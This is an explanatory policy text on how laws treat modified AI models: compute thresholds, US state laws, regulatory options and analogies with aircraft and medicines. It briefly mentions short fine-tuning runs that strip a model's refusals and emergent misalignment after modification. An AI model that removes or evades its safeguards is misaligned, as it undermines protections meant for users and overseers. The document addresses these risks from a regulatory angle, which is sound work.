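1. In earlier experiments on training language models, the loss varied by about 1% for reasons unrelated to computation. A fall of about 2% is therefore needed for 95% confidence that a model has really improved.
2. In the same experiments, loss fell in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.15.
3. The computation must therefore grow by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15), which is about 1.144, for the loss to fall by 2%. This is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

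Suppose a developer has trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Adding 1.2 × 10²⁵ would bring the total above 10²⁶, but it would not count because it is only 13% of the original, below the 15% line. Adding 1.5 × 10²⁵, or 17%, would count, and the developer would have to report the model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that crossing the 15% line at that scale costs more than $15 million, so the rule would affect only large organisations.

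By the same formula, the EU's one-third threshold corresponds to a fall in loss of about 4%. Neither percentage means that a model has become dangerous. The calculation also assumes more training on general text. A modifier who trains on a narrow subject can greatly change a model's behaviour without improving its general predictions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 15% threshold would be about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, still 150,000 times the compute used for the clinic's job.

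President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so the proposal no longer has a federal rule to attach to.

### State laws in the United States

California's legislature passed a rule much like the EU's in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Under the bill, fine-tuning would have produced a new regulated model if the original had taken more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result would have counted as a derivative of the original. For an original model at the 10²⁶ threshold, 3 × 10²⁵ operations is 30% of the training computation. In vetoing the bill, Newsom questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on a system's risks.

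A year later the governor signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer later applies to an earlier model, so splitting the training into stages does not avoid the threshold. However, the law regulates developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much computation, so someone who downloads a frontier model and briefly fine-tunes it to remove its safeguards does not become a frontier developer.

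SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Frontier developers must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and they must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, along with cheaper models distilled from them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53, including in how it counts computation. The amended act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

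The clinic's model is far outside both laws, since even Meta's original training took less than a hundredth of 10²⁶ operations.

### Three routes for regulators

Regulators who want to address smaller modifications have to decide whom to hold responsible. Williams and colleagues compare three approaches, which governments can combine.

A regulator could require modifiers to register, update the original model's documentation, test their models or report incidents. It could then act directly against someone who makes a model more dangerous, and careful modifiers would know what the law requires. But there are many modifiers, and compliance costs fall most heavily on small ones. Some would give up modifying models, and others would ignore the rules. Modifiers may also lack information about the original model that they need to assess their own.

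The law could require original developers to test how modification might increase a model's risks and to leave a safety margin for it. It could also require hosts to vet their customers, watch for forbidden training data and limit the amount of fine-tuning. This approach keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what several of them already do. It does not work well for open-weight models, because their developers cannot monitor or withdraw copies. It might also encourage companies to forbid useful modifications or to store customers' data for longer than necessary. If the rules covered only original developers, a company could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that it was not allowed to do itself.

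Under liability law, courts can hold a modifier liable for carelessness even if no regulator foresaw the particular danger. But they act only after someone has been harmed, and the injured person may struggle to prove that a modification caused the harm. Contracts can also shift the cost from one company to another. Voluntary guidance is quicker to produce and easier to revise, but someone who wants a harmful model will ignore it. The clinic could already follow some of this guidance by choosing an original developer that publishes documentation and accepts incident reports, and by recording its own changes.

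Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and making original developers responsible for considering likely modifications. They would regulate modifiers only if harm from derived models continued despite those measures. In that case, they suggest asking three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier intentionally or knowingly alter the safeguards in a significant way?
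3. If not, does the modifier have another reason to believe that the risk may have become unacceptable? Reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in a high-risk field or the use of a great deal of computation.

A modifier who answers yes to the first question and to either of the others would have to register and show that the risk is still acceptable or that it has taken effective measures against that risk. Williams and colleagues would consider an exemption if the original developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. A worst-case test before release could provide that evidence.

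The table compares how the different tests would treat four modifications.

| Modification | Computation relative to the original | Above the EU's one third? | Above 15%? | Covered by the three questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's fine-tuning | 0.0001% | No | No | Probably not |
| A short fine-tuning run to remove refusals | Usually far below 1% | No | No | Yes, if the law regulates the original |
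| Continued pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter model on 974 billion tokens | 6.5% | No | No | Only if there is another sign of unacceptable risk |
| Composer 2 | About 300% | Yes | Yes | Possibly, because of its computation or capabilities |

The three questions deal with deliberate removal of safeguards much better than a computation threshold does, but they are harder to enforce because a regulator has to establish what the modifier knew. They also give careless modifiers an advantage over those who test. If the clinic never tests its model, it can truthfully deny knowing that the safeguards have changed, even if refusals have weakened. Requiring a short automated safety test, which costs little, would remove that advantage.

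### Modified aircraft and medicines

Regulators of aircraft and medicines have dealt with modified products for decades. Williams and colleagues describe how both regulatory systems work and what AI regulators might adopt from them.

In the United States and the EU, an aircraft design needs a type certificate before anyone can use it commercially. A company that wants to change the design, for example by adding wingtips that save fuel, needs a supplemental type certificate. It has to show that the new part is safe and that the whole aircraft remains safe with it attached. Minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength or handling, get less scrutiny. A fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate.

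Medicines regulators also sort changes by their likely effect. In the EU and the UK, a manufacturer can make a minor change to an approved medicine by notifying the regulator, but needs prior approval for a change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. A company that wants to sell a generic copy must show that the copy is equivalent to the original. In the United States, the copy must, among other things, have the same active ingredient, strength and form.

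Both systems are based on how a change affects the finished product, whereas the EU's one-third rule is based on how much compute the change used. AI rules could similarly require a modifier to show that its model still passes the original's safety tests, and require a full assessment only for major changes.

However, the comparison fails partly because aircraft and medicines have an approved original, so the regulator can ask whether the modified version is still as safe. Neither the EU nor the two American states require a licence before a developer releases a general-purpose model. The clinic can compare its model with Meta's, but no authority has decided that Meta's model is safe enough for patient notes.

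Engineers can usually tell in advance which parts of an aircraft a change could affect. Emergent misalignment shows that people who modify language models often cannot predict which behaviors a change will affect, so classifying a modification as minor or major requires at least a brief test of the finished model.

Safety measurements for models are also less settled than measurements for drugs. Different laboratories should get nearly the same answer when they measure the amount of an active ingredient in a tablet, but a model's harmful-response rate can change with the benchmark, the judge and the temperature setting. Before requiring a derived model to be equivalent to its original, a regulator would have to specify all three and decide how large a difference to accept.

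Finally, an aviation authority can ground an aircraft because it knows who operates it, but nobody has a complete list of who runs a derived model. A partial remedy would be to copy EU food law, which requires food businesses to record whom they bought each product from and whom they supplied. If modifiers had to keep similar records, each could pass a warning about a flawed model to the next. The clinic could easily record where it got its weights, but a repackager whose files anyone can download anonymously would have no list of recipients to warn.
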